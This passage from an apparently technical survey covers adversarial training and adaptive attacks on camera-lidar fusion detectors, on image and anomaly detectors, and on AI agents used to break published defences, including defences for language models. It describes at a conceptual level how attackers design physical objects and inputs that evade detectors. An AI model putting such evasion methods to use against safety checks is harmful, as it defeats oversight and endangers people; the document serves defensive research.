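θ* = argmin_θ E[ max_δ L( f(x₁ + m₁δ₁, …, xₙ + mₙδₙ; θ), y ) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct answer and L for the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from y. E is the average over the training scenes. The attacker's change to sensor i is δᵢ, which must stay within a budget εᵢ if the sensor is in I and must be zero otherwise. The mask mᵢ can confine the change to part of the input, such as the area around each car.

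Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so developers alternate between the two halves:

1. They take a batch of scenes with correct labels.
2. They hold the model fixed and search, usually in small steps, for changes that raise the loss without exceeding the budget.
3. They hold those changes fixed and adjust the parameters slightly, so that the loss on the altered scenes falls.
4. They go back to the start with the adjusted model and search again, because the old changes may no longer be the worst ones.

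What the model learns depends heavily on which sensors the search may alter. Suppose a camera and a lidar each estimate the distance to a car, and the model reports the average wc + (1 − w)l, where c is the camera's estimate, l is the lidar's and w is a weight between 0 and 1. An attacker can shift either estimate by up to a metre. (This is an invented example, far simpler than any real detector.)

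If the search alters only the camera, the worst error is w metres, so training lowers w to zero. Camera attacks then have no effect, but a lidar attack moves the answer by a full metre, compared with half a metre for an even average. If the search alters either sensor but not both at once, the best weight is one half and the worst error is half a metre. If it shifts both in the same direction, the worst error is w + (1 − w) = 1 metre for every weight, so training cannot reduce it.

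Unlike a fixed average, a neural network can learn to recognise signs of tampering and change how much it relies on each sensor from scene to scene, but this only works if the tampering leaves signs.

### Why the inner search is expensive

An ordinary training step runs the model forwards on a batch and then backwards to work out how to adjust the parameters. Each step of the inner search takes about as much computation, so training with a ten-step search takes roughly eleven times as much as ordinary training. Wang and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation by using a method that takes a single search step from a random starting point. But each time their attack moved the lidar points, they still had to rebuild the dense depth map that their detectors took as input.

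Generating an attack takes much more computation still if it has to look like a real object to every sensor. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, by Tu, Li and colleagues, describes the steps for an object on the roof of a vehicle. The program traces the lidar's beams to find which ones would hit the object, draws the object as the camera would see it in sunlight, and works out what the object hides and what hides it. It must then work backwards through these steps to calculate how a change in the object's shape or colour would affect the detector's error.

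With M for the object and R for the rendering into each sensor, the problem becomes

min_θ max_M E[ L( f(R_cam(x₁, M), R_lidar(x₂, M); θ), y ) ].

The changes are coordinated and physically consistent because the same M appears in both inputs. The maximum is now outside the average because one object has to work in every scene. An attacker who could design a new object for each scene would do at least as well, so training against a universal object prepares the model for a somewhat weaker attacker.

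Making one such object from scratch takes a long time. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) needed about 20 hours on one graphics processor to produce a camouflage for a car. A developer who repeated that after each of 1,000 updates to a detector would wait more than two years.

Tu and colleagues therefore kept one object throughout training and continued to improve it, a shortcut they adapted from an earlier method called Free Adversarial Training. They updated the object five times for every update to the detector. A single update changes the detector only slightly, so an object that fooled it before the update is still a good starting point. A universal object can also be reused from one batch of scenes to the next, unlike a change designed for one image, which is useless for another.

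The saving has a drawback that is hard to measure. The detector trains only against one evolving object and close variants of it. If a very different shape would fool the detector, five small updates at a time may never reach that shape.

### Training against attacks on one sensor or on both

Wang and colleagues experimented on driving recordings from two public datasets, Waymo and KITTI. They built early-fusion and late-fusion versions of YOLOv4, a standard image detector. The early-fusion version received depth as extra image channels, while the late-fusion version extracted features from the image and the depth map separately and then joined them. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones, averaged over cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

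Fusion improved performance even without adversarial training. On unaltered Waymo scenes, early fusion scored 0.361 and late fusion 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera-only model and 0.238 for the lidar-only model. The fused models were also more robust when the attack altered only one sensor.

Training against attacks on the whole image cut the clean score of early fusion from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the model less robust to image attacks, except for attacks so strong that every model did badly. Late fusion gained some robustness to whole-image attacks, but little or none to attacks confined to the boxes around cars.

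Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to an unrealistically powerful training attacker. Because the attacker could alter any pixel, the model's predictions became very conservative, with boxes far larger than the cars inside them. Such boxes would be of little use for judging whether a vehicle can pass. When they confined the training attack to the area around cars, the model kept more of its accuracy.

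The drop to 0.200 is also the worst in their published results on unaltered scenes. On KITTI, the same whole-image training lowered the early-fusion score by 14%, compared with 45% on Waymo. The KITTI scores below are all for unaltered scenes. Other researchers designed the AVOD detector for camera and lidar from the start, and its scores cover only cars.

| Attack used in training | Early fusion | Late fusion | AVOD |
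|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| Whole image | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Image, around cars | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
| All lidar points | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
| Lidar, around cars | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 |
| Both sensors, everywhere | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
| Both sensors, around cars | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

Every form of adversarial training reduced accuracy. The drop was always smaller when the training attacks were around cars than when they covered the whole input, and it was smallest in all three columns when they were around cars on both sensors.

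Hardening one sensor also weakened the other. On Waymo, training on whole-image attacks made the detectors much less robust to lidar attacks. Training on lidar attacks reduced robustness to image attacks by less, and the late-fusion model trained on lidar attacks around cars lost none. A shift in reliance like the one in the averaging example would explain this pattern, but Wang and colleagues did not test for the cause.

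Joint adversarial training, which used simultaneous attacks on camera and lidar, was meant to fix this but helped only a little. Early fusion withstood whole-image and whole-lidar attacks better than it did without adversarial training, though Wang and colleagues call the improvement unremarkable. Late fusion still did worse under image attacks than its version without adversarial training. When the attack moved only the lidar points around cars, every jointly trained model did worse than the models without adversarial training.

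These results provide less evidence about coordinated attacks than the phrase "joint training" suggests. The Waymo comparisons test jointly trained models against attacks on one sensor at a time, so they don't measure how the models perform when both sensors are attacked. The training attacks also altered pixels and points within separate limits, without requiring the two to show the same scene. A detector could in principle learn to exploit the mismatch, which wouldn't help against a real object that appears consistently to both sensors. The test sets were also small, with 202 scenes for Waymo and 118 for KITTI.

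A separate experiment on AVOD gave more encouraging results for training on a single sensor. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) altered the camera image but not the lidar data. Their attacks initially hid vehicles in 94% of attempts and created false ones in 89%. Adversarial training lowered these rates to 63% and 51%, again with some loss of precision on clean scenes.

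Park and colleagues had objected that an earlier paper, which shares three authors with *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, joined existing parts together instead of testing a proper fusion design. The choice of detector matters. AVOD relied mostly on lidar: when Park and colleagues paired the image from one scene with the lidar from another, 91% of the potential boxes still matched the lidar. Yet changes to the image alone could override the lidar. An attack success rate of 63% is in any case far too high for a detector on which a car depends, and Park and colleagues present it as a reason to look for better training methods.

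### Training a model to ignore one bad source

The averaging example had only two sensors, so when they disagreed there was no way to tell which was right. With three, a model can look for the one that disagrees with the other two. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to do this.

Their design starts from a finished model with k sources, each with its own feature extractor. They add a small network o that compares the k sets of features and produces k + 1 probabilities: one for each source being the corrupted one, and one for all the sources being clean. They also replace the usual merging step with k + 1 alternatives. The alternative eᵢ merges everything except source i, and the last one merges everything. The output is the weighted sum

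z_out = o₁e₁(z) + … + oₖeₖ(z) + oₖ₊₁eₖ₊₁(z),

where z stands for all the features together. If the network is sure that the lidar is corrupted, nearly all the weight goes to the alternative that leaves the lidar out.

During training, Yang and colleagues attack each source in turn, designing each attack against the current version of the defended model. They train the model to give the right answer despite the attack, and the comparison network to identify which source changed. The feature extractors stay fixed, so only about 3% of the parameters need training on the KITTI task, and the model avoids much of the accuracy loss that adversarial training usually causes.

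The KITTI version takes a camera image, a lidar depth map and a stereo depth map calculated from a pair of cameras. Without the defence, average precision for cars fell from 93.5% on clean scenes to 14.3% when the attack altered the image, 1.6% when it altered the lidar map and 3.6% when it altered the stereo map. Evidently, having two clean sources out of three gave no protection by itself. With the defence, average precision was 90.6% on clean scenes and 85.1%, 87.8% and 89.8% under adaptive attacks on the image, lidar map and stereo map, respectively.

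Training on attacked data does not explain all of the gain. Yang and colleagues trained an older design, which learns how much weight to put on each source, in the same way, and its precision under attack was between 42% and 57%. Comparing the sources also seems to matter, and it works best when they overlap. On KITTI, the network identified the corrupted source more than 93% of the time. In a video task that combined pictures, motion and sound, which have less in common, it did so only 73% to 89% of the time.

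All of this depends on the other sources being uncorrupted. If an attacker makes two sources out of three agree on a false scene, a network trained well to discard the source that disagrees will discard the correct one. The design cannot represent this case, because none of its k + 1 probabilities stands for two corrupted sources. It relies on a learned version of the majority condition from state estimation theory, where correcting one false sensor requires at least three sensors in total.

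The three KITTI sources are also less independent than they seem. The experiment altered the camera image but left the stereo depth map unchanged, even though that map is computed from camera images. On a real car, painting an object or tampering with the cameras would probably change both. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* directly challenges the assumption that an attack changes only one source, because it attacks camera and lidar through one object. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several sources, and attacks with physical objects, to future work.

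### One object rendered into both sensors

The experiment by Tu and colleagues came closer to a coordinated attack than the other training experiments described here, because their rooftop object altered the image and the lidar points consistently. They counted an error when the detector missed the vehicle under the object or when it reported an object that did not overlap any real one.

On XENITH, a large collection of driving data, the object caused one of the two errors in 49.76% of cases. The image was more vulnerable than the lidar. An object optimised only for its effect on the image succeeded in 49.59% of cases, compared with 15.33% for one optimised only for its effect on the lidar and 9.17% for objects with random shapes and textures.

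Adversarial training with the evolving object reduced the attack's success rate from 49.76% to 14.97% and lowered average precision on clean data by about half a point. Tu and colleagues then added feature denoising, which inserts extra layers into the image network to smooth out its features. This reduced the success rate to 10.82%, with clean precision at 83.97%, compared with 84.64% for the undefended detector. JPEG compression, which strips fine detail from the image and needs much less computation, left the undefended success rate almost unchanged at 49.60%.

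This trade-off is far better than the one on Waymo, where early fusion lost almost half its clean score without improving robustness. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but realistic limits on the attacker seem to make the training problem easier. A rooftop object can alter only a small part of each scene, and it has to alter both sensors' data in a way that real geometry allows. Consistent with this, training attacks around cars do less damage than training attacks on the whole image.

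Almost all of the gain came from fewer missed vehicles. With both defences, the rate of missed vehicles fell from 43.15% to 3.57%, below the 5.06% that random objects caused in the undefended detector. The rate of false objects fell only from 11.77% to 7.53%, still well above the 4.15% for random objects.

False objects arise partly from the way the detector combines its sensors. It gives each lidar point the features of the matching pixel in the camera image. Objects that are far apart on the road can be neighbours in the image, so an error of a few pixels can attach the rooftop object's features to a point a long way behind it. Tu and colleagues identify two sources of such errors. First, an object influences the features of pixels beyond its own edges, because each feature summarises a patch of the image. Second, the lidar sweeps round continuously while the camera takes its picture in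 an instant, so on a moving car the match between points and pixels is slightly out of date for much of the sweep. Training changes the detector's parameters but not this matching rule. Tu and colleagues conclude that fusion needs to take more account of geometry and timing.

The reliability of the 10.82% figure depends on which object was used in the test. An attacker facing the hardened detector would design a new object against it from scratch, probably more than once. Tu and colleagues describe how they updated the object during training, but the main text of their paper does not say whether they optimised a new one against the finished detector. If they tested with the original object or one left over from training, the detector had already learned to cope with it, and a new object might do much better.

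Their results also show how much a mismatched object can understate the danger. Against the undefended XENITH detector, an object designed for a detector trained on KITTI succeeded in only 16.88% of cases, compared with 49.76% for an object designed for the XENITH detector. The success rate was therefore two-thirds lower without any defence. The two datasets also differ in image resolution and hardware, which probably accounts for part of the loss. Training brought the rate down to 14.97%, only slightly below the mismatched object's rate against an undefended detector. The training may have worked, but this figure alone cannot establish that. Many defences that looked strong against old attacks have later failed against new ones.

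### Retraining against camouflage in 2026

The October 2026 study by Lyu and colleagues uses only cameras, but six at once. Detectors such as BEVFormer combine the views from all round a car into one map seen from above. The attack covers another car in a printed pattern, so every camera with that car in view captures the same pattern from its own angle. Two blurring methods and JPEG compression were again poor defences, and compression even made the attack stronger.

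Lyu and colleagues designed the pattern against the base version of BEVFormer and tested it in a driving simulator. The base version's average precision was 0.618 for a normally painted car and 0.191 for the camouflaged one. They then retrained each model on 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car, with camera arrangements different from those in the test. The base version recovered to 0.615, but recovery varied more among the other models. The last three rows of the table show models that mark the areas of the road occupied by vehicles, and their scores measure overlap with the true areas.

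| Model | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after retraining | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 | 99% |
| BEVFormer small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 | 44% |
| BEVFormer tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 26% |
| BEVFormer base, two tasks | 0.750 | 0.329 | 0.683 | 84% |
| BEVFormer small, two tasks | 0.634 | 0.331 | 0.599 | 88% |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 | 141% |
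| Cross View Transformer | 0.609 | 0.307 | 0.567 | 86% |
| SinBEVT | 0.570 | 0.273 | 0.549 | 93% |

The recovery to 0.615 shows that BEVFormer can learn to detect a car in this particular pattern. Lyu and colleagues report no new camouflage designed against the retrained models. In terms of the formula, they solved the inner maximum once, for the original model, and then minimised against that solution. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a new pattern would work as well as the first.

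Some of the models may have learned the pattern itself. After retraining, Lift-Splat-Shoot scored higher on the camouflaged car than it had on the normally painted one. This could happen if the model had come to treat the distinctive pattern as a sign of a car, in which case the improvement would not transfer to a different pattern.

The retrained models may have improved simply because they were given 500 more simulated samples, camouflaged or not. The models were first trained on real recordings and did badly on simulated images even without an attack. The base version scored 0.309 on the normally painted car, which rose to 0.618 after Lyu and colleagues trained it on 500 ordinary simulated samples. A comparison with models retrained on 500 more ordinary samples would separate the effect of the camouflage from that of the extra data, but the published results do not include one. They also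 omit the retrained models' scores on normally painted cars, so any loss of accuracy on those cars is unknown.

The newer attack in *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) keeps one simulated object consistent across the camera images, the lidar points and the earlier frames that a detector stores. Training against such an attack would require rendering the object into the past frames too, which would add computation to every inner step.

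### Attacks left out of training

It seems natural to train against the strongest available attacker and expect protection against weaker ones. For example, an attack confined to the boxes around cars is a special case of an attack on the whole image with the same budget, so it can never do more damage to any given model than the whole-image attack can.

But Wang and colleagues found that models trained on whole-image attacks were much easier to fool with attacks around cars than models trained directly on attacks around cars. This can happen because the formula rewards only a low worst-case error under the larger attack, so a model can satisfy it by performing at the same mediocre level everywhere. The oversized boxes are an example of this. Training against too strong an attacker can therefore prepare a model poorly for a realistic one.

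Training on everyday disturbances transfers even less to attacks. Park and colleagues trained a detector on images with fog, snow and other common distortions. This reduced the success rate of their attacks only from 94% to 92% for hiding vehicles, and from 89% to 85% for creating false ones. Robustness to bad weather is worth having for other reasons, but it is almost no evidence of robustness to attackers.

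Yang and colleagues report the most encouraging results on transfer. Their defended models also withstood several other kinds of attack better than the alternatives did, including attacks that aimed for a particular wrong answer. However, all of these attacks altered a single source, so none of them violated the design's central assumption.

Tu and colleagues warn that their training is specific to one threat model and may not carry over to other changes. A rooftop object of a different size, or an object beside the road, would already differ from what their detector was trained on. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, likewise describe adversarial training as liable to fail against new attacks, as well as resource-intensive. They are summarising earlier work, and their own experiments include no adversarial training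 and disturb only one sensor at a time.

A detector can also look robust only because the test used the wrong attack. Cui and colleagues adapted an older attack, which changes only an object's shape, and tried to hide a traffic cone from BEVFusion, a camera-lidar detector with no special defence. It succeeded in 3% of the cases where BEVFusion had detected the unaltered cone. Their own attack, which changes both shape and colour, succeeded in 81%. If BEVFusion had first undergone adversarial training, a tester with only the older attack might have credited the training for the low success rate.

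A common test procedure would at least make results easier to compare. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) proposes one for lidar detectors, with open-source code. Detectors that combine sensors would need an equivalent that also specifies how the adversarial object appears to the camera. Li and colleagues' May 2026 survey lists *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* under adversarial training in its table of defences for combined sensors, although that paper's attacks are not physically consistent between camera and lidar.

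### From simulation to the road

Training needs thousands of altered scenes with known answers, so developers generate them by computer. The model gets no training on anything these scenes omit. Tu and colleagues omitted transparent and reflective materials, and the shadows that a real object would cast, because these would have required much more elaborate rendering. Their hardened detector therefore trained only on matt objects that cast no shadows, and its 10.82% figure applies only to those conditions.

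The results of Lyu and colleagues give a rough idea of how wide the gap between simulated and real images can be. The base version of BEVFormer was trained on real recordings, and its precision on simulated images doubled after a little fine-tuning on such images. If this gap can halve a detector's score without any attack, training on simulated attacks may also lose much of its benefit on real images. The size of that loss has to be measured, and it could differ between renderers.

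The researchers tested the attack itself outdoors by sticking the printed camouflage on a full-size Audi and photographing it with six cameras mounted like those of a self-driving car. The base version of BEVFormer missed the camouflaged car in 49.6% of the cases where it had detected the normally painted one. Three other detectors, which the researchers had not used to make the pattern, missed it in 51% of such cases on average.

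Simulation was a poor guide to the size of the effect. In the simulator, an older camouflage lowered the base detector's average precision only from 0.618 to 0.567, but on the real car it caused the same detector to miss 30% of the cases. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but a developer who relied on the simulator would probably have dismissed the older pattern as harmless. Lyu and colleagues name lighting and the distortion of the printed pattern on the car's curved surface as likely causes of the gap, and leave measuring each to future work.

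All the detectors in the outdoor test were undefended. None of the training experiments described here tested a hardened detector on a physical object, and Cui and colleagues have not yet tried their attack with a real camera and lidar. A convincing road test would start with a detector that has finished training, build new objects to fool it, and record them with both sensors. It would also need kinds of objects that the developers had not trained on, since an attacker could choose them.

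## Tests by attackers who know the defence

Lyu and colleagues report tests of their retrained detectors only against the original camouflage, but a real attacker could study a retrained detector and print a different pattern. In an adaptive attack, the tester likewise studies the defence and designs an attack to beat it. Researchers have tested defences for image classifiers this way since 2017, and most have failed.

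### How to design the test

Testers have to attack a model f and its anomaly detector as one system. Write g(x′) for the detector's alarm score and τ for its threshold. An altered input x′ within the threat model is a successful attack only if

f(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) ≤ τ,

so that the model gives a wrong answer and no alarm sounds. In a fused system, x′ includes the readings of every sensor that the attacker can alter.

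Testing the two parts separately can make the system look much safer than it is. Suppose attacks on the model succeed on 80% of inputs and the detector catches 95% of those attacks. It is tempting to conclude that only 4% get through. But whoever made those attacks ignored the detector, and an attacker who aims at both parts together may do far better. (The figures are invented.)

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three attackers. One doesn't know there is a detector, one knows how the developers trained it but not its exact parameters, and one knows the parameters too. They consider withstanding the first attacker the minimum for any detector. Testing against the second matters only if the detector withstands the first and fails against the third.

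Testers can check whether a failed attack was simply weak by running it until it stops improving and by trying several different attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring each input by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, their average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

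Readers can also judge the strength of a test from the attacker's budget, which is the amount of change the attacker may make to an input. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) discusses a detector for altered images of handwritten digits. Its developers reported that it missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks, with false alarms on up to 20% of ordinary images. But they had allowed changes much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. With that budget, an attacker can often replace an image of one digit with an ordinary image of another, so the attack in the test must have been weak.

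A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold, because a detector that always raises an alarm catches every attack. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors on small colour photographs, although the detectors' designers had made no claims about such images. They found that catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of harmless photographs. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most published tests of defences for AI agents leave out the false alarm rate.

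The acceptable false alarm rate also depends on how often the detector runs. At the rate Nijsse and colleagues chose for their water-plant detector, scoring a new window every five seconds would produce about 86 false alarms a day.

### The record since 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Six did significantly worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

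Two of the ten detectors show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Both were trained on adversarial examples and caught at least 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored them. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to evade them, every attack succeeded, and the images needed only about a tenth more change than they did against an unprotected model.

Many attacks rely on a model's gradient, which shows how its error changes as its input changes. A defence can make standard attacks fail by making the gradient useless, even though the inputs that fool the model still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences that hide gradients in this way, and broke seven of nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations.

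Researchers responded by testing more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests, and they broke every one and found that most added no robustness.

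The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues built stronger attacks without new techniques, and concluded that the problem was how people tested defences. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. All but one of the design teams replied to them, and those that did agreed that the attacks worked.

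Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and left out near-duplicates, so the fact that all thirteen failed is not an estimate of how many would fail in general. But they did not select the defences by result, and all thirteen had passed expert review. Adversarial training is the exception among defences without a proof, and Tramèr calls it the only one to have stood the test of time.

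*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) still describes detectors and input filters as defences that work against known attacks but fail against stronger or better-tuned ones. A November 2026 experiment in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested filters on pictures of web-shop pages that an AI agent had to read. With JPEG compression, the agent's accuracy fell from 40.0% under attacks that ignored the filter to 8.3% under adaptive ones. With added random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops are much larger than the margin of error.

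Keeping the details of a defence secret may not help much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks designed against one image-cleaning filter also worked against others built on the same general idea. An attacker who knows only what kind of filter a system has could therefore develop an attack on a substitute filter.

### What a strong detector would imply

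A theorem of Tramèr's can show that a detector's reported results are hard to believe even before anyone attacks it. Call a detector robust at distance ε on an ordinary input x if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects anything. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

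1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier gives the same label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches within ε/2 of x̂ for some input x′ that the detector accepts, and gives the label of x′.
3. If there is no such input, it guesses.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The detector accepts x, and it never accepts an input within ε of x that has the wrong label. If it accepts x̂, the label is therefore correct. If it rejects x̂, the search will still find an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂. Any x′ that the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the classifier's answer is again correct.

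For example, suppose a sensor normally reads 0 when a tank is empty and 10 when it is full. A detector accepts readings within 1 of either value and rejects the rest. It is robust at distance 8, because changing either reading by up to 8 never produces an accepted wrong answer. If an attacker changes 0 to 4, the detector rejects the reading. The classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted readings only between 0 and 1, and correctly answers "empty".

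The halving has the same cause as the factor of two in secure state estimation. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. If computing time is unlimited, being able to raise an alarm therefore at most doubles the distance at which a defence can be robust.

For a neural network, the search in the second step is usually far too slow to run, so the theorem can't be used to build a practical classifier. Tramèr argues that its implications are still surprising, because the construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and the evidence suggests that a shortage of data, rather than computing power, limits robust classifiers. If a simple detector implies a classifier far better than any known one, either its designers have made a breakthrough without noticing or their test was too weak.

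Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best then known. He estimated each detector's robust accuracy by subtracting its rates of ordinary errors, missed attacks and false alarms from 100%. For one detector of attacks on small photographs, these rates were 5%, 19% and 20%, giving a robust accuracy of 56% at a distance of 4. The theorem then implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier had 10%.

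Certified results fit the theorem much better. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at a given distance, and a separate detector had a certified accuracy of 37% at twice that distance.

A detector can pass the check and still be broken. Roth and colleagues' 2019 detector was one of the two whose results looked plausible, but Tramèr and colleagues broke it along with twelve other defences.

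Tramèr applied the check only to image classifiers, and it is less useful for sensing systems, which can use information that image detectors lacked. The theorem still holds for a detector with extra sensors, but the resulting classifier uses those sensors too. If a detector compares a camera with a lidar that the attacker can't reach, its success may come from the lidar, so the poor record of camera-only classifiers is no reason to doubt it. The same applies to a detector that uses a physical law, such as the mass balance of a tank.

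When distance is measured by the number of falsified sensors, the theorem's guarantee can be empty. A detector that catches any one false sensor has ε = 1, so the classifier is guaranteed to tolerate only half a false sensor, which in practice means none. The theorem does imply a method for correcting one false sensor if the detector catches any two, which is consistent with the conditions for secure state estimation.

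The proof also requires a distance measure in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Tramèr points out that the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjoining pixels they cover, doesn't have this property, because two small patches in different places do not make one patch of twice the size. Stickers on road signs and objects on car roofs probably raise the same problem, so the theorem may not cover many attacks that use real objects.

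### AI systems as testers

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences they studied. This is a fair objection to fixed programs such as AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and checks that they have converged. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark. It is good for weeding out weak defences, but its attacks are not tailored to the defence being tested.

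An AI agent can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents succeed. Two members of the team also co-wrote the 2020 paper. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of image defences from published research and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it cut a model's accuracy to less than half of its normal value. In the March 2025 version, the best agent on the research code broke 11 of the 51 defences, and another agent broke 18 of the 24 simplified ones.

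By July, the published version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that a group of agents together broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4, the best single model cited, broke 30% of the research defences. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores understate what agents can do at the end of 2026.

Even in 2025, a defence that survived was not necessarily robust. The best agent in the March version couldn't get 20 of the 51 research defences running in a usable form, so it never attacked them. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library. Untidy code protected these defences, and it will protect them less as agents get better at programming. A successful attack in the benchmark isn't conclusive either, because some implementations were simplified or poorly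 tuned.

Work on language models supports the same conclusion. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and their co-authors bypassed 12 recent defences, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attack methods that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones, and the researchers argue that every new defence should at least be tested against automated attacks of this kind.

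The cost of testing matters because many defences have never faced a serious attack. Carlini and colleagues note that academics rarely consider breaking a single defence publishable, so experts have had little reason to attack defences one by one. Their agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. A defence may be unbroken only because nobody has tried to break it, and at these prices someone may soon attack any defence whose code is public.

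The benchmark covers only small pixel changes to images, so its scores do not carry over to fused sensing systems. An agent attacking a vehicle's detector would also have to run the driving software and keep the camera and lidar data consistent with each other. This takes more work to set up, but much of that work is programming.

Developers can run the same agents on their own defences before release. A defence that passes still needs retesting as the agents improve. In the published benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the research defences and Claude Opus 4 broke 30%, so some defences that withstood the older model failed against the newer one.

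## Anomaly detectors in industrial plants

Most of the defences that adaptive attacks defeated had only a single image to examine. A detector in a water plant receives readings from dozens of instruments, and these readings depend on one another because pipes, pumps and physical laws connect them. How much this helps the defender depends on which relations the detector checks and how tightly it checks them.

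### How the detectors work

One type of detector starts from a physical model, which engineers derive from equations or fit to the plant's records. At each time step, the model predicts the next reading from the latest readings and control commands, and the detector tests the residual. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, distinguish two kinds of test. A stateless test compares one residual at a time with the threshold. A stateful test also takes earlier residuals into account. CUSUM, for example, keeps a running total

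Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold of its own. Engineers set the allowance δ above the average residual in normal operation, so the total stays near zero in a healthy plant. A persistent residual of 2δ might never trigger a stateless test, but it adds δ to the total at every step. Urbina and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that most of it used stateless tests.

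A second type of detector checks invariants, which are relations that always hold in normal operation. Programs can mine them from a plant's records. Nijsse and colleagues built a miner that looks for pumps and valves whose on and off states split a flow reading into distinct, tight clusters. It also fits each tank's level changes to the metered flows and keeps equations that explain at least 60% of the variation. With these settings, it found five invariants in the records of SWaT, the water-treatment testbed.

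Other miners find far more rules. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) reports 4,502,209 rules from seven days of normal SWaT data, after reducing the readings to yes-or-no conditions. The plant has only 51 sensors and actuators, so most of these rules must overlap heavily, and the rule count is a poor measure of how much of the plant they cover.

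Where the checks run also matters. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a set of invariants that its team installed both inside SWaT's six controllers and on a computer that read from the historian, the plant's data archive. The visiting attack teams could alter readings on the network or in the historian, so the two copies might not receive the same data.

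The third type uses a model trained on normal behaviour. An autoencoder reconstructs the readings it receives, while a forecasting model predicts the next readings from recent ones. GDN, a graph neural network that Deng and Hooi published in 2021, learns which sensors are related and forecasts each sensor's readings from those of related sensors. TranAD, which Tuli, Casale and Jennings published in 2022, reconstructs short stretches of data with a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older and simpler method, finds the combinations of readings that vary most in normal operation and flags unusual movement in the remaining combinations.

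Developers usually set a detector's threshold at a high percentile of its scores on attack-free data. This gives the intended false alarm rate only while the plant keeps behaving as it did in that data, and methods that guarantee the rate need assumptions of their own. Some researchers instead choose the threshold that best separates normal records from labelled attacks. Few plants could do this, since most have no recorded attacks.

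### The SWaT recordings

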